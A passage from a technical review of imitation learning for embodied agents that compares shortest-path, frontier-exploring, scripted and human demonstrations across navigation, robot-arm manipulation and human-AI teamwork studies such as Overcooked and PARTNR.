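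Memory and vision are the next candidate explanations, and SPOC's own tests show large effects for both. HM3D-OVON used the same memory length and the same family of image encoder, but its shortest-path clone scored only 5.1%. Replacing its transformer with a recurrent network made almost no difference to cloning from frontier exploration (10.5% against 11.1%), although it lowered the score by several points with DAgger or reinforcement learning alone. So memory and vision were not enough in scanned houses.

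However, the two networks processed images differently. HM3D-OVON's reduced each image to a single list of 768 numbers before it considered the target, while SPOC's kept separate descriptions of many parts of the image and combined them with the instruction. When Ehsani and colleagues replaced that stage with a simpler one, the success rate for object search fell from 55.0% to 42.5%. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from this difference in image processing.

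House complexity is the most promising of the untested explanations. A clone that picks a direction at random and sticks to it, as in the earlier corridor example, will often be right in a small house with few doors but rarely in a large one. This could be tested directly by training policies on shortest paths in generated houses of increasing size and comparing each with a policy trained on frontier exploration in the same houses. Running both kinds of exploring expert in SPOC's original houses would test the other explanation. Neither experiment appears in the four papers.

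The papers also disagree less than their conclusions suggest. All four results are compatible with human demonstrations being the best source for a given number of steps, since neither SPOC nor HM3D-OVON tested human demonstrations. The results directly conflict only on whether agents learn better from a scripted explorer than from a shortest-path planner, and the scripted explorers were different programs.

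### Follow-ups in 2026

Recent work has raised success rates a great deal but has not repeated the original comparison. *IntentNav* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) states that navigation policies are still commonly trained on shortest paths, sometimes with exploration data added. Its own system uses human demonstrations, and another leading system uses frontier exploration. The strongest new evidence is about what limits a policy when the expert it learns from does explore.

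In *StopWatch*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) generated 3.1 million frontier explorations in 329 scanned or designed scenes and used them to fine-tune a vision-language model, a network already trained on large amounts of images and text. When the resulting policy searched for kinds of object that had never been targets in training, it came within 25 centimetres of one in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%, often walking straight past the object.

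They then gave the same policy a correct description of what was in view and how far away the target was, and success rose to 89%. About half of the gain came from episodes in which the policy had previously reached the target but failed to stop there. The rest came from episodes in which it had never got that close, in some cases because it had stopped at the wrong object.

Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to how rarely a demonstration teaches recognition. Exploring looks much the same whatever the target is, so every step of every demonstration helps teach it. But the decision to stop appears only once per demonstration, and only for the kinds of target in the training set.

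Their solution is a second network that describes the view to the policy. On a corrected version of HM3D-OVON's test with new kinds of target, the combined system succeeded in 69.6% of episodes. With perfect descriptions, the policy reached 91.6%, close to the 96% of the expert it copied. A policy can therefore learn almost all of a frontier explorer's searching ability from demonstrations. PIRLNav's plateau at about 45% was probably not a limit of frontier data itself. However, Liu and colleagues changed the number of scenes, the network and the amount of data at once, so we can't tell which mattered.

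General-purpose models don't yet solve the recognition problem. When Liu and colleagues replaced their description network with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and supplied the correct distances, the success rate was 81.4%, compared with 78.6% for their own network under the same conditions. Each step took about nine times as long with GPT-6 Astra.

They also found that the benchmark was unreliable. Some targets had no label or the wrong one, and an agent sent to find a "couch" got no credit for stopping at a "sofa". After the team removed 23% of the episodes in the test with new kinds of target and merged equivalent names, the frontier expert's measured success rose from 72% to 96%. PIRLNav had a similar problem. In 27% of its best policy's failures, the robot had reached a correct object that lacked a label. Such errors lower the measured success of good policies more than that of bad ones, so they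 may have made the differences between experts look smaller, but they could hardly have created a gap as large as PIRLNav's.

Cai and colleagues reused Habitat-Web's human demonstrations but changed what the policy copies. Their program replays a recording, builds a map and lists the frontiers at each decision. It then checks later parts of the recording to find which frontier the person went on to explore. If a person in a hallway could have gone towards the kitchen or the bedrooms, and the kitchen frontier soon disappears from the map, the program labels "kitchen" as the person's choice. A vision-language model learns to make these choices, and ordinary path-finding code moves the agent.

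They compared several ways for the policy to act on HM3D:

| What the policy does | Success |
|---|---|
| Predicts the next movement from five recent images | 35.4% |
| Picks a frontier at random | 58.7% |
| Picks a frontier as a person would | 82.2% |

The random policy had learned nothing about where to look, but it still went to the target once the system had detected and verified it, and it did far better than a network that predicted individual movements. A map and a few rules can evidently provide much of what the earlier studies hoped to get from demonstrations. The human choices then added more than 23 points.

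With 23,767 demonstrations, the system also reached 53.8% on the Matterport3D benchmark, where Habitat-Web had reported 35.4% with 70,000. When Cai and colleagues reproduced the Habitat-Web method, they got 14.6%, so the original figure may depend on details of the training. They did not train their system on a planner's choices, which would have shown whether it needed people. A shortest-path expert could supply such choices automatically, but it would always pick the frontier that leads to the target, even with no sign that the target was there.

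Poddar and colleagues kept the all-knowing expert but changed the training. In their method, ASTEROID, the expert takes over after the learner's own attempts. They tested it on object search in a simulated home. The learner's success improved with each round of training and came close to that of a policy built to search systematically. But the test used only one training run and one home, so it doesn't show that the method works in unfamiliar houses, which all four earlier experiments measured.

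Poddar and colleagues' results also disagree with HM3D-OVON about DAgger. They found that having an all-knowing expert label each step made learners worse than plain cloning, because the labels pull the learner towards several possible targets at once. In HM3D-OVON, the same kind of labels raised success from 5.1% to 13.4%. Both effects may be real, since a robot in a cluttered house must recover from many ordinary mistakes, such as getting stuck behind a table, and the expert's labels help with those even when they are useless for deciding which room to try next.

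## Robot arms: choosing among many valid motions

Recordings of a planner moving a robot arm to pick up a mug can be hard to learn from, even when the mug is in plain view and every recording ends in success. This is because an arm can usually reach the same place in many ways. It can pass a jar on the left or the right, keep its elbow high or low, and take the mug by the rim or the handle. Two successful demonstrations may therefore contain opposite actions in nearly the same situation.

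Planners that search at random, such as the rapidly-exploring random tree, are especially prone to this because the side on which they pass an obstacle depends on chance. A learner cannot predict that side from the scene, even with all the scene information the planner had.

### The average of two good motions

Suppose an obstacle stands straight ahead of the gripper. A sideways action of −1 takes the gripper past it on the left, +1 takes it past on the right, and 0 drives it into the obstacle. Half of the demonstrations go left and half go right. A simple policy for continuous actions outputs one number, $x$, and training minimises the squared difference between $x$ and the expert's action. Averaged over the demonstrations, that loss is

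$$\tfrac12(x+1)^2+\tfrac12(x-1)^2=x^2+1$$

The loss is smallest at $x=0$, so the trained policy hits the obstacle, even though no demonstration did. A policy that always passed on the left would be safe, but its loss would be 2, twice that of the policy that crashes. More demonstrations don't help as long as they split evenly between the two sides.

Here the policy averages the actions themselves, which is worse than the averaging in the hallway with two doors, where the policy still turned one way or the other.

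A *diffusion policy* can represent both options. During training, the program takes an action $a$ from a demonstration, mixes it with random noise $\varepsilon$, and has the network predict the noise from the result:

$$a_k=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_k$ is close to 1 when there is little noise and close to 0 when there is almost only noise. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise in several steps until an action is left.

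The network still trains on a squared error, but the half-cleaned action now indicates which option to aim for. Suppose its value is 0.5. If $\bar\alpha_k=0.5$, the best estimate of the original action, by Bayes' rule, is about 0.61, which is still a compromise. If $\bar\alpha_k=0.9$, the estimate is above 0.999, so the policy passes to the right. Different starting noise would have led it to the left.

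This solves only part of the problem. The network still needs enough examples to learn the options in each situation, and it needs more when the expert varies more. The policy may also choose left, then choose right when it observes the scene again a moment later.

Robots can reduce this switching by committing to longer stretches of movement or by taking their recent actions into account, but then they respond less to what they see. In *Scalable Behavior Cloning with Open Data, Training, and Evaluation*, Allshire, Singh and colleagues (2026) feed their policy its last few actions so that each new stretch of movement continues smoothly from the one before. In one trial, the gripper missed a bottle and carried on to the bin anyway. In a separate test, a policy trained further on t-shirt folding finished 5 of 10 shirts with four past actions as input and 8 of 10 with only one.

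### Measuring how inconsistent a planner is

In *Should We Learn Contact-Rich Manipulation Policies from Sampling-Based Planners?*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether a planner's randomness makes its demonstrations harder to copy. In their main task, two robot arms turn a cylinder 60 centimetres wide by 180 degrees on a table. The arms reach their joint limits before the turn is complete, so they have to let go and take hold again. In another task, a robot hand with 16 joints turns a six-centimetre cube to a requested orientation.

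Both tasks are difficult to demonstrate by teleoperation because the usual equipment tracks only the end of each arm, while these robots push with their forearms or coordinate several fingers. This is a good reason to use a planner.

The team began with a random-tree planner adapted to pushing. At each step, the planner either tries a new grasp at a position the object has already reached or picks a random target position and computes a movement that pushes the object closer to it. Because the planner uses simplified contact physics, the team ran its plans in a full simulator and recorded what happened.

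They measured inconsistency with Shannon entropy. They divided the table into five-centimetre squares and recorded which of 16 directions the object moved in from each square. If $p_b$ is the share of movements in direction $b$, and $B$ is the number of directions, the entropy is

$$H=-\sum_{b=1}^{B}p_b\log_B p_b$$

The measure is 0 if the object always leaves a square in the same direction and 1 if all directions are equally common. An even split between two of the 16 directions gives 0.25. The team made similar measurements for the object's rotation and for the timing of new grasps.

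The random-tree planner had high entropy in most of the squares. At most points in a demonstration, the chance that it was changing its grip was close to 50%. It also sometimes moved the object away from the goal because it was heading for a random intermediate position.

For comparison, the team wrote a greedy planner. It always makes the movement that brings the object closest to the final goal, and picks a new grasp only when a joint reaches its limit. The grasps are still random, but the intermediate positions are gone. Diffusion policies trained on the two kinds of data had these success rates over 100 simulated tests:

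| Demonstrations | Random tree | Greedy planner |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 44% | 99% |
| 500 | 63% | 98% |
| 1,000 | 88% | 99% |
| 5,000 | 84% | 100% |

Training on 100 greedy demonstrations worked better than training on 5,000 from the random tree, even though the random tree's data covered slightly more of the possible situations. The random tree's demonstrations gave conflicting actions in those situations. Training on a wider range of states helped in the tray experiment by Boyalakuntla and colleagues, but there a single teacher labelled all of them.

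However, the greedy planner's paths are both more direct and more consistent, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects. A planner that took the same roundabout route every time would have shown how much of the gain came from consistency alone.

The greedy-trained policy also worked on real arms, succeeding from 18 of 20 starting positions after training on only 100 simulated demonstrations. A motion-capture system supplied the cylinder's position, so the policy did not have to interpret camera images. Zhu and colleagues did not test a policy trained on random-tree data on the real arms, so the two policies were compared only in simulation. Even the greedy-trained policy sometimes hesitated between turning the cylinder clockwise and anticlockwise, which slowed it down.

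### The price of consistency

For the cube, Zhu and colleagues used a fixed network of routes, because greedy planning gets stuck when fingers have to work around each other. A cube can sit squarely in the hand in 24 orientations, and the planner moves between these using three prepared rotations and a fixed set of grasps. It then computes a final adjustment of at most 63 degrees to reach the requested orientation. Most of each demonstration therefore consists of the same few movements, and only the last part varies much.

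The final adjustment varies more and so needs more examples, so the team recorded 5,000 demonstrations of it alone, in addition to 1,000 full demonstrations. A single policy trained on all of them reached arbitrary orientations in 57% of simulated tests. Using one policy for the main rotation and another for the adjustment raised this to 68%. On a real hand, the two policies together succeeded in 15 of 24 trials.

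The most common failure on the real hand occurred when the cube landed in a position absent from the training data and the policy could not continue. The prepared rotations make this more likely, because they never produce such positions. The team couldn't use DAgger to fill the gap, since their planner cannot find a solution from an arbitrary position.

So a generator has to vary the situations without varying its responses more than necessary. Peng and colleagues' task skeletons are one compromise, because their generator still varies the grasp, the approach angle, the lift height and the planner's starting guess.

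### Same route, different actions

A planner's route can be worth copying even when its individual movements are not, as with MoMa-NMP, the mobile robot that reaches into drawers and shelves. The planner cuRobo often failed to find a way through a crowded room under realistic limits on speed and distance from obstacles. Kan and colleagues therefore let the planned path pass within four millimetres of an obstacle and let the robot's base travel at six times its real maximum speed.

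This produced usable routes with poor movements. To correct the movements, the team placed the simulated robot at each point along the route and gave the next five postures as targets to a controller that moves more smoothly. The controller moved towards them while avoiding obstacles, and the learner trained on the controller's five movements instead of the planner's. The routes, network and observations stayed the same.

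| Movements used for training | Success | Collision before reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|
| The planner's | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| The smoother controller's | 64.8% | 34.1% |

The policy trained on the planner's own movements had learned where to go, reaching the area of the goal in 99.7% of scenes if collisions are ignored. Its problem was probably that the planner's paths left too little room for error. A planner that follows its path exactly can pass four millimetres from a shelf, but a policy that strays a centimetre towards the shelf will hit it.

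This is a different weakness from the random tree's inconsistency. The new movements were both smoother and farther from obstacles, and the test doesn't show which difference mattered more. Because the clone trains on squared error, it could also have averaged conflicting movements into harmful ones here, but Kan and colleagues did not measure how consistent either set of movements was.

The smoother movements also remained useful later in training, when the cloned policy guided the controller that would teach it in further practice. The policy and controller together solved 92.5% of test problems when the policy had learned from the smoother movements, and 88.0% when it had learned from the planner's.

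### Human operators also disagree

People may be no more consistent than planners, since habits and skill differ from person to person. The 2021 robomimic study, a standard reference on robot learning from human demonstrations, compared recordings from one proficient operator with those from several people of mixed ability, and found the mixed-ability recordings generally harder to learn from. The study also included machine-generated data, but this came from reinforcement-learning agents at various stages of training, so it doesn't show how people compare with planners.

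The strongest argument for human data is now the range of tasks it covers. ABC-130K, which Allshire and colleagues released in June 2026, has 134,806 teleoperated recordings of 195 tasks, totalling 3,553 hours on a two-armed robot station that costs about $8,000. At the North American labour price given earlier, $290 an hour, collecting that much data would cost about $1 million.

Some of these tasks are out of reach for today's planners. People used the robot to lace shoes, fold paper planes, tie up bouquets and take credit cards out of a wallet. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that simulators can't yet model contact between soft objects realistically and planners can't yet plan for it effectively, whereas a person only needs to see the shirt to start folding it. *MolmoB0T*'s planner-trained policy did much better than a policy trained on real data at picking up and placing objects, which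 simulators handle much better than soft contact.

Policies trained first on ABC-130K also did better on four tasks that require precision, such as putting caps on pens, than policies trained only on the task itself. Starting from an internal collection of 7,000 hours worked better still. Even with that much data, the best diffusion network turned all the mugs the right way up in only 2% of trials, though it threw all the bottles into a bin in 73.5%.

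Allshire and colleagues found that data is difficult to fit when operators do a task in different ways. Their general policy never succeeded at folding a cardboard box. They recorded ten more hours under a stricter procedure, so that everyone folded the box in much the same way, and further training on this data raised performance to 24%. Recording more under the same rules would probably have helped, but they considered it too expensive to do for every difficult task. Instead, operators took over when the policy got into trouble, and the policy learned from those corrections.

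### Labelling the differences

Another way to handle disagreement is to tell the learner whose demonstration it is seeing. Allshire and colleagues tried this with t-shirt folding by adding an anonymous operator number to the instruction during training. One operator took 59 seconds per recording on average. Another took 205 seconds and folded less neatly. At test time, the team could ask the same policy for either person's style:

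| Training recordings | Operator requested | Shirts completed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's, no labels | none | 4 of 10 | 302 s |
| The fast operator's only | none | 2 of 10 | 369 s |
| Everyone's, labelled | none | 6 of 10 | 247 s |
| Everyone's, labelled | fast | 8 of 10 | 237 s |
| Everyone's, labelled | slow | 5 of 10 | 277 s |

Training only on the fast operator's recordings produced the worst result, even though they were the most consistent. There were just 19.5 hours of them, and the policy soon began to overfit. A planner avoids this tradeoff between consistency and quantity because it can generate as many consistent demonstrations as needed. When people provide the demonstrations, labels let the policy learn from everyone and still act like one person. With only ten trials per row, though, some of these differences may be luck.

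The labels seem to have helped more here than the strategy labels did in NetHack, probably because an operator's style stays the same for the whole task, so whoever runs the robot can choose it in advance. The NetHack network, in contrast, had to infer which strategy applied at each moment.

Some labels have to change during the task. A crumpled shirt and a folded one can look alike to the camera, and in 5 of 10 trials that began with a half-folded shirt, the policy flattened the shirt again. The team then trained a separate network to recognise the stage of the task and add it to the instruction, and the policy did not repeat the mistake in the next 10 trials.

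The same idea could work for planners. A generator could automatically label every demonstration "left" or "right" according to which side of an obstacle the path takes. Zhu and colleagues removed most of the variation instead, so their study doesn't show whether labels would have made the random-tree data good enough to train on.

### People and generators on the same tasks

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) made the most direct recent comparison of human and generated data in *LocoManiLab*, a set of simulated household tasks for a humanoid robot. They trained two vision-language-action models, which take in images and instructions and output movements, on 20 tasks in kitchens, living rooms, bedrooms and bathrooms.

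The human recordings came from operators with virtual-reality headsets and hand controllers. The team also generated data in two ways:

- **Synthesis** used no recording of the task. A route-finder planned where the robot should walk, and geometric rules determined where its hands should go. A neural network then turned these targets into whole-body movement.
- **Augmentation** started from a single human recording of each task. The program varied the timing by up to 4% and moved the robot and objects by a few centimetres.

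In both cases the team kept only the attempts that completed the task. The success rates in simulation were:

| Training data | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 82.0% | 89.2% |
| Synthesis | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| Augmentation | 58.2% | 51.7% |
| Human and synthesis | 71.8% | 85.2% |
| Human and augmentation | 82.5% | 85.0% |
| All three | 46.2% | 84.5% |

Human data was by far the best single source for both models. Adding generated data to it usually made the policy worse, even though every generated demonstration had succeeded. GR00T N1.7 lost more than 35 percentage points when trained on all three sources.

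Wang and colleagues did not match the amounts of data or balance the sources during training, and longer recordings counted for more, so the generated data may have outweighed better examples. They also tested the policies on the tasks and in the rooms used for training, which favours human recordings made there. The test doesn't measure how much generated data helps where nobody has recorded anything, which is where it is most likely to help.

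The synthesised data also comes only partly from a planner. A planner chose the walking routes, but a learned model produced the movements. That model was of little use until the team adapted it to household tasks, which raised the model's own success rate on a separate set of tasks from 39.7% to 90.7%.

Results also differed between short and long tasks, which the averages don't show. Four of the 20 tasks combined several steps, such as walking somewhere and then handling an object. On these, augmentation raised GR00T N1.7's success rate from 56.2% with human data alone to 68.8%, but lowered π0.5's from 76.2% to 63.7%. With only four such tasks and 20 attempts at each, neither result is enough to support a general rule.

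### Multiplying a few human demonstrations

The augmentation result looks better given how little human work it took. Twenty recordings, one per task, were enough for success rates above 50%. The program made 1,606 attempts to vary them, and 1,000 passed its checks.

MimicGen, a widely used generator, goes further by adapting recordings to new arrangements of objects. If a banana is ten centimetres to the left of where it was in the recording and points in a different direction, the program can shift and turn the gripper's approach to match, then run the new motion in the simulator. It can also join adapted pieces into a longer task. The program adds variety to skills that a person demonstrated, such as how to approach and grip the banana.

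Xu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *EXPERTGEN*, compared this approach with scripted demonstrations on one task, stacking a banana on a can. They recorded six human demonstrations and used a later version of MimicGen to turn them into 1,000. A policy cloned from 1,000 scripted demonstrations succeeded only 16.3% of the time, and one cloned from the MimicGen demonstrations did substantially better.

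Both datasets were the same size and a program had produced most of the motion in each, so it probably mattered that the movements originally came from people. But the team picked this task because the script had done badly on it, and a better script might have narrowed the gap.

Xu and colleagues point out that the method shares a weakness with planner data. Few adapted demonstrations show a recovery, because every one stays close to a successful original.

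### Improving imperfect demonstrations

The main part of *EXPERTGEN* starts from poor demonstrations and improves on them with reinforcement learning. A language model uses a library of basic skills to write a script for each task, and a diffusion policy learns from 1,000 demonstrations generated by that script.

Reinforcement learning then trains a second network to choose the random noise from which the policy starts, leaving the policy itself unchanged. In the obstacle example, some starting noise leads to the left and some to the right. If a cup on the right makes that side unsafe, the second network can learn to supply noise that leads to the left. The robot keeps making movements much like the script's, but it learns which of them work in a given situation. The reward is 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise.

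| Task | Script | Cloned policy | Reinforcement learning alone | Cloned policy, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a banana | 56.3% | 69.8% | 0.0% | 99.8% |
| Stack a banana on a can | 26.6% | 16.3% | 0.4% | 67.0% |
| Put an object in a closed drawer | 9.4% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 80.7% |
| Place a strawberry in a bowl | 43.0% | 6.6% | 1.5% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning can improve a cloned policy that rarely succeeds. In the drawer task, the clone succeeded once in 200 attempts, but thousands of simulations running at once produced enough successes to learn from. Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning found almost no successes. The number of demonstrations mattered little above about 200, although performance fell noticeably with only 50.

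Reinforcement learning also makes up for some gaps in the script's data. In one experiment, the banana always started in the left half of the workspace during the demonstrations. The cloned policy lifted it in 39.2% of tests across the whole workspace, and reinforcement learning raised this to 76.8%. Demonstrations from both halves gave a near-perfect result, so the choice of demonstrations still mattered after practice, as it did in PIRLNav.

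For an industrial assembly test, a team made demonstrations by recording a script that took parts apart and playing the recordings backwards, since fitting a plug into a tight socket is hard to script but pulling it out is easy. The reversed motions were imperfect, because a plug that slides out smoothly can jam on the way in. Reinforcement learning corrected for this and reached a success rate of about 91%.

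To see whether the improvement carries over to real robots, Xu and colleagues trained camera-based policies on 20,000 demonstrations from either the original scripts or the improved policies. On a real arm, policies trained on either kind of data succeeded at lifting a banana 80% of the time. Those trained on the scripts' data succeeded at opening a drawer 10% of the time, compared with 65% for those trained on the improved data. Opening the drawer requires sustained contact, during which small errors in the script's motion matter more.

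The approach requires practice in a simulator, so it can't be used for tasks nobody can simulate well. It is also limited to movements the original policy can produce. If no demonstration passes the obstacle on the left, there may be no starting noise that produces that path.

### Mixing simulated planner data with real human data

Some policies trained only in simulation work well in the real world. After its further training, MoMa-NMP reached the goal in 62 of 80 trials in real rooms it had never seen. One reason is that Kan and colleagues showed the learner only what the robot's sensors would have seen. In a separate set of 44 trials, a policy trained this way succeeded 35 times, and one trained on complete views of the scene succeeded 24 times. The second policy had learned to rely on information it wouldn't have, and it often drove into the hidden parts of obstacles.

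MoMa-NMP's motions avoid contact, but pushing and gripping depend on friction and weight, which simulators get slightly wrong. A common remedy is co-training, in which a policy learns from many simulated demonstrations and fewer real ones at the same time.

In 2025, Adam Wei and co-authors studied the effect of adding simulated demonstrations to real ones for planar pushing, in which a robot slides an object across a table to a target position. The simulated demonstrations greatly improved the policy on the real robot, especially when there were few real ones. Performance rose with the amount of simulated data and then levelled off, but it levelled off higher when there was more real data. Planner data can therefore reduce the number of human demonstrations a robot needs, but past a certain point only more real data helps.

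They also found that accurate physics seemed to matter more than realistic images for this task. Some visual difference between simulation and reality even helped, because the best policies learned to distinguish the two. Such a policy can push one way in the simulator and another on the real table, much as the labelled t-shirt policy could fold like either operator.

A policy's ability to tell data sources apart can also hurt its performance. Allshire and colleagues recorded their original box-folding data inside a white enclosure and the later corrections without it. When they trained on the corrections alone, the policy picked up on the change of background and performed worse. They had to mix in the older recordings and the uncorrected parts of the new ones, so that only a tenth of the training data came from the latest corrections.

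## Working with human partners

Almost all the agents described so far acted alone. When a person works alongside an agent, the person's behaviour is part of the agent's environment. For example, whether a pan will be free in ten seconds depends on the person as well as the robot, so a planner can't predict the results of its actions without some model of the person.

The simplest model is another planner. A *joint planner* searches for the best combination of actions for both partners, then carries out its own half. Let $J(\pi_A,\pi_H)$ be the team's expected reward when the agent follows policy $\pi_A$ and the person follows policy $\pi_H$. The joint planner solves

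$$\max_{\pi_A,\;\pi_H} J(\pi_A,\pi_H)$$

as though it could choose the person's policy too. In reality, the agent needs the policy that works best on average across the ways people actually behave, written here as a distribution $P_H$:

$$\max_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_H\sim P_H}\bigl[J(\pi_A,\pi_H)\bigr]$$

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show how much the difference can matter. In both games, the agent moves left or right, and then the person moves left or right.

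In the competitive game, the person tries to keep the agent's payoff low. The agent goes right because it gets at least 3 there, even against the person's best reply. If the person makes a mistake, the agent gets 7.

In the shared game, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because both can get 8, the best payoff in the game, if the person makes the better choice there. If the person makes the other choice, both get 1, the worst payoff.

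An agent that assumes its opponent will always make the strongest move can only gain from the opponent's mistakes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is why agents trained entirely against other agents can still beat human experts at Go. In cooperative tasks, however, assuming that a teammate will always make the best move can leave the agent much worse off when the teammate makes a mistake.

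### Overcooked

To test this, Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, which has since become the standard test of teamwork between people and agents. Two cooks move around a small grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 steps for the soup to cook, then put it in a dish and serve it. Each soup served earns the team 20 points. The cooks can't talk, so they can't clear up confusion by text chat, as the pairs in TEACh did.

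The study used five kitchens:

| Kitchen | Main difficulty |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | The cooks easily bump into each other |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs |
| Coordination Ring | The cooks have to circle the kitchen without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can make and serve a soup alone |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is quicker than carrying them around it |

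In one situation, a soup is ready to serve and another pot still needs an onion. The fastest plan is for the person to add the onion while the agent serves the soup, but the person is already going for a dish. An agent that assumes an optimal partner will go for a dish too, so nobody adds the onion.

The team recorded pairs of people on Mechanical Turk and kept about 16 games per kitchen, each about 1,200 steps long. They split the games in half and cloned a policy from each half, using one clone as a training partner for agents and the other as a simulated person for testing them. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones did about as well as an average person in the first three kitchens but much worse in the last two.

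Several kinds of agent then played with the simulated person:

- **Self-play agents** learned by reinforcement learning with copies of themselves.
- **Population-trained agents** learned in groups of three, with variations of the best agent replacing the worst.
- **Clone-trained agents** learned by reinforcement learning with the first human clone as their partner. In most kitchens they started with self-play, because otherwise they tended to let the clone do all the work.
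- **The human clone** also played as an agent in its own right.
- **Planners** either planned jointly or used the clone to predict the partner's moves.

The joint planner worked like this:

1. Before the game, compute the best pair of routes for every combination of starting points and destinations.
2. Search for the best way to divide jobs such as fetching an onion or serving a soup, looking three deliveries ahead.
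3. Take the first action of the agent's half of the plan.
4. See what the partner did, then plan again from the new situation.

The planner replans at every step, so it still has a plan after an unexpected move. But each new plan assumes that the partner will play optimally from then on.

### Results with simulated and real people

The self-play and population-trained agents did very well with copies of themselves but struggled to match even the plain human clone when paired with the simulated person. Agents trained with a human clone did better than both, and came closer to an upper limit set by agents trained with the simulated person itself.

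Planning took so much computation that Carroll and colleagues could test it in only two kitchens. The joint planner scored higher with a copy of itself than the self-play agents did with copies of themselves, but its score dropped sharply when it was paired with the simulated person. Much of the drop seemed to come from timing, because the planner assumed optimal movement and people move much more slowly.

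A planner that knew exactly how the simulated person would act did much better. But a planner that used the other human clone as its model often got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and earned little or nothing. Planning with a wrong model of the partner can be worse than planning with no human model at all. The setup made this more likely, though, because both players always took their most likely action to keep the search manageable, which left no randomness to break a deadlock.

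In the test with real people, 60 Mechanical Turk workers each played all five kitchens with one type of agent. The clone-trained agent had the highest average score in three kitchens and roughly tied for the highest in the other two. Its overall lead over both the self-play and population-trained agents was statistically significant, and in some kitchens it and its human partners outscored pairs of people.

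The lead was smaller than in simulation, probably because real people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when its partner was in the way. People learned to move aside, which the simulated person couldn't learn to do.

The result also depended somewhat on which games the team counted. They excluded 41, including many in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way to see what it would do. With those games included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

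The agents' behaviour helps explain the scores. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agent used only one of the two pots, so it waited at that pot while its partner filled the other. In Coordination Ring, it usually acted as if everyone would circle in one direction and kept colliding with people who went the other way. The clone-trained agent used both pots and often adapted to the direction its partner chose.

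Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation. The human clone acts more randomly than a self-play partner, so training with it may prepare an agent for more situations, whether or not the clone resembles a person. They thought this unlikely because the joint planner can handle any situation and still did badly, but they acknowledged that reinforcement learning across a wide enough range of situations might recover most of the lost performance.

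### Cloning a planner's half of the plan

None of the agents in this study was trained to imitate planner demonstrations, and the joint planner never played with real people. Applying the results to agents that imitate a planner is therefore an inference.

Such a clone is likely to have trouble because both partners in the recordings follow the plan. When a real partner doesn't, the planner can at least plan again, but the clone faces a situation absent from its training data (covariate shift). The recordings also show only one way of responding to a partner, which is to rely on them to do the other half of the job.

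*PARTNR* (Chang, Chhablani and colleagues, 2024) reports a more direct test, although with a simulated partner. PARTNR is a benchmark of 100,000 household tasks for a robot and a person in 60 simulated houses. Some tasks have to happen in a certain order, and some include steps that only the person can do, such as washing dishes.

The team fine-tuned a small language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, to choose the robot's next high-level action, such as exploring a room or picking up a cup. They compared two sources of demonstrations:

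- **A scripted expert** planned every step for both partners in advance. It knew where everything was and had the program that checks whether the task is complete.
- **A larger language model**, with 70 billion parameters, controlled the robot without knowing where objects were at the start. Another language model played the person.

In both cases they kept only successful episodes and removed failed actions. The two datasets were of similar size, with 13,939 examples from the script and 15,889 from the large model. Each resulting policy then worked with a simulated person controlled by a language model:

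| Source of demonstrations | Expert's own success | Success after fine-tuning | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted expert | 84% | 63% | 3,478 |
| Large language model | 73% | 70% | 3,229 |
| Both | – | 69% | 3,553 |

Although the script was the better expert, its demonstrations were worse for the model to imitate. Chang and colleagues had expected them to be better, because the script had access to the completion test and so could have taught the model how to break an instruction into parts.

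The result fits the inference from Overcooked, but it also fits the imitation gap, because the learner had to search for objects and the script never did. Training the same model to work alone would help separate the two explanations, since any remaining difference couldn't come from the partner.

### PARTNR with real people

For its tests with people, the team used the fine-tuned model that had learned from the large language model. Its training data therefore came from neither people nor a search algorithm. The 129 participants controlled a simulated person with keyboard and mouse. They worked alone, with another participant who controlled the robot, or with a robot that a language model controlled:

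| Team | Success | Steps | Subtasks done by the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 93% | 3,047 | – |
| Two people | 93% | 2,370 | 59% |
| Person and large model | 91% | 4,268 | 16% |
| Person and fine-tuned small model | 92% | 3,443 | 26% |

Two people working together finished 22% sooner than one person working alone. A person working with a robot controlled by the fine-tuned model took 13% longer than a person working alone, even though the robot did a quarter of the work.

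Chang and colleagues blame poor coordination, especially the models' failure to track what their partner was doing. Tests without people support this. When one large model controlled both the robot and the simulated person, tasks took 2,298 steps. With a separate model for each, they took 3,295, more than the 2,519 a single agent needed. The separate models often repeated each other's work or moved objects that had nothing to do with the task.

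Wasted actions can't be the whole explanation with real people, though, since they made up 13% of actions in teams with the fine-tuned model and 15% in teams of two people. Decision speed probably mattered too. The large model took about 4.6 seconds to choose each action and the small one about half a second, and people finished much sooner with the small one. A person may have to wait for a slow robot if, for example, the plates can't go on the table until the robot has moved the last candle off it.

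The high success rates mostly reflect people's ability to correct mistakes. Two language models paired together completed about 70% of tasks under favourable conditions, while people paired with either model completed more than 90%. Language models have improved a lot since this 2024 study, so the delays may well be smaller now. But the study shows that success rate alone is a poor measure of a robot partner, because a person can complete the task even when the robot performs badly.

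### Clones of people also struggle with strangers

Demonstrations from people don't automatically solve the problem, because people differ. *Moving Out* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured how much these differences matter in a two-player game about moving furniture. The game simulates weight, shape and friction, so two players carrying a large object through a narrow gap have to push in compatible directions.

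They recorded more than 1,000 games by pairs drawn from 36 people and divided the players into two groups. They then trained a separate policy on each group's games. A policy's partner in the test had learned either from the same group or from the other one. In a further study, 32 people played with the two strongest types of policy. The table shows the average share of the task completed:

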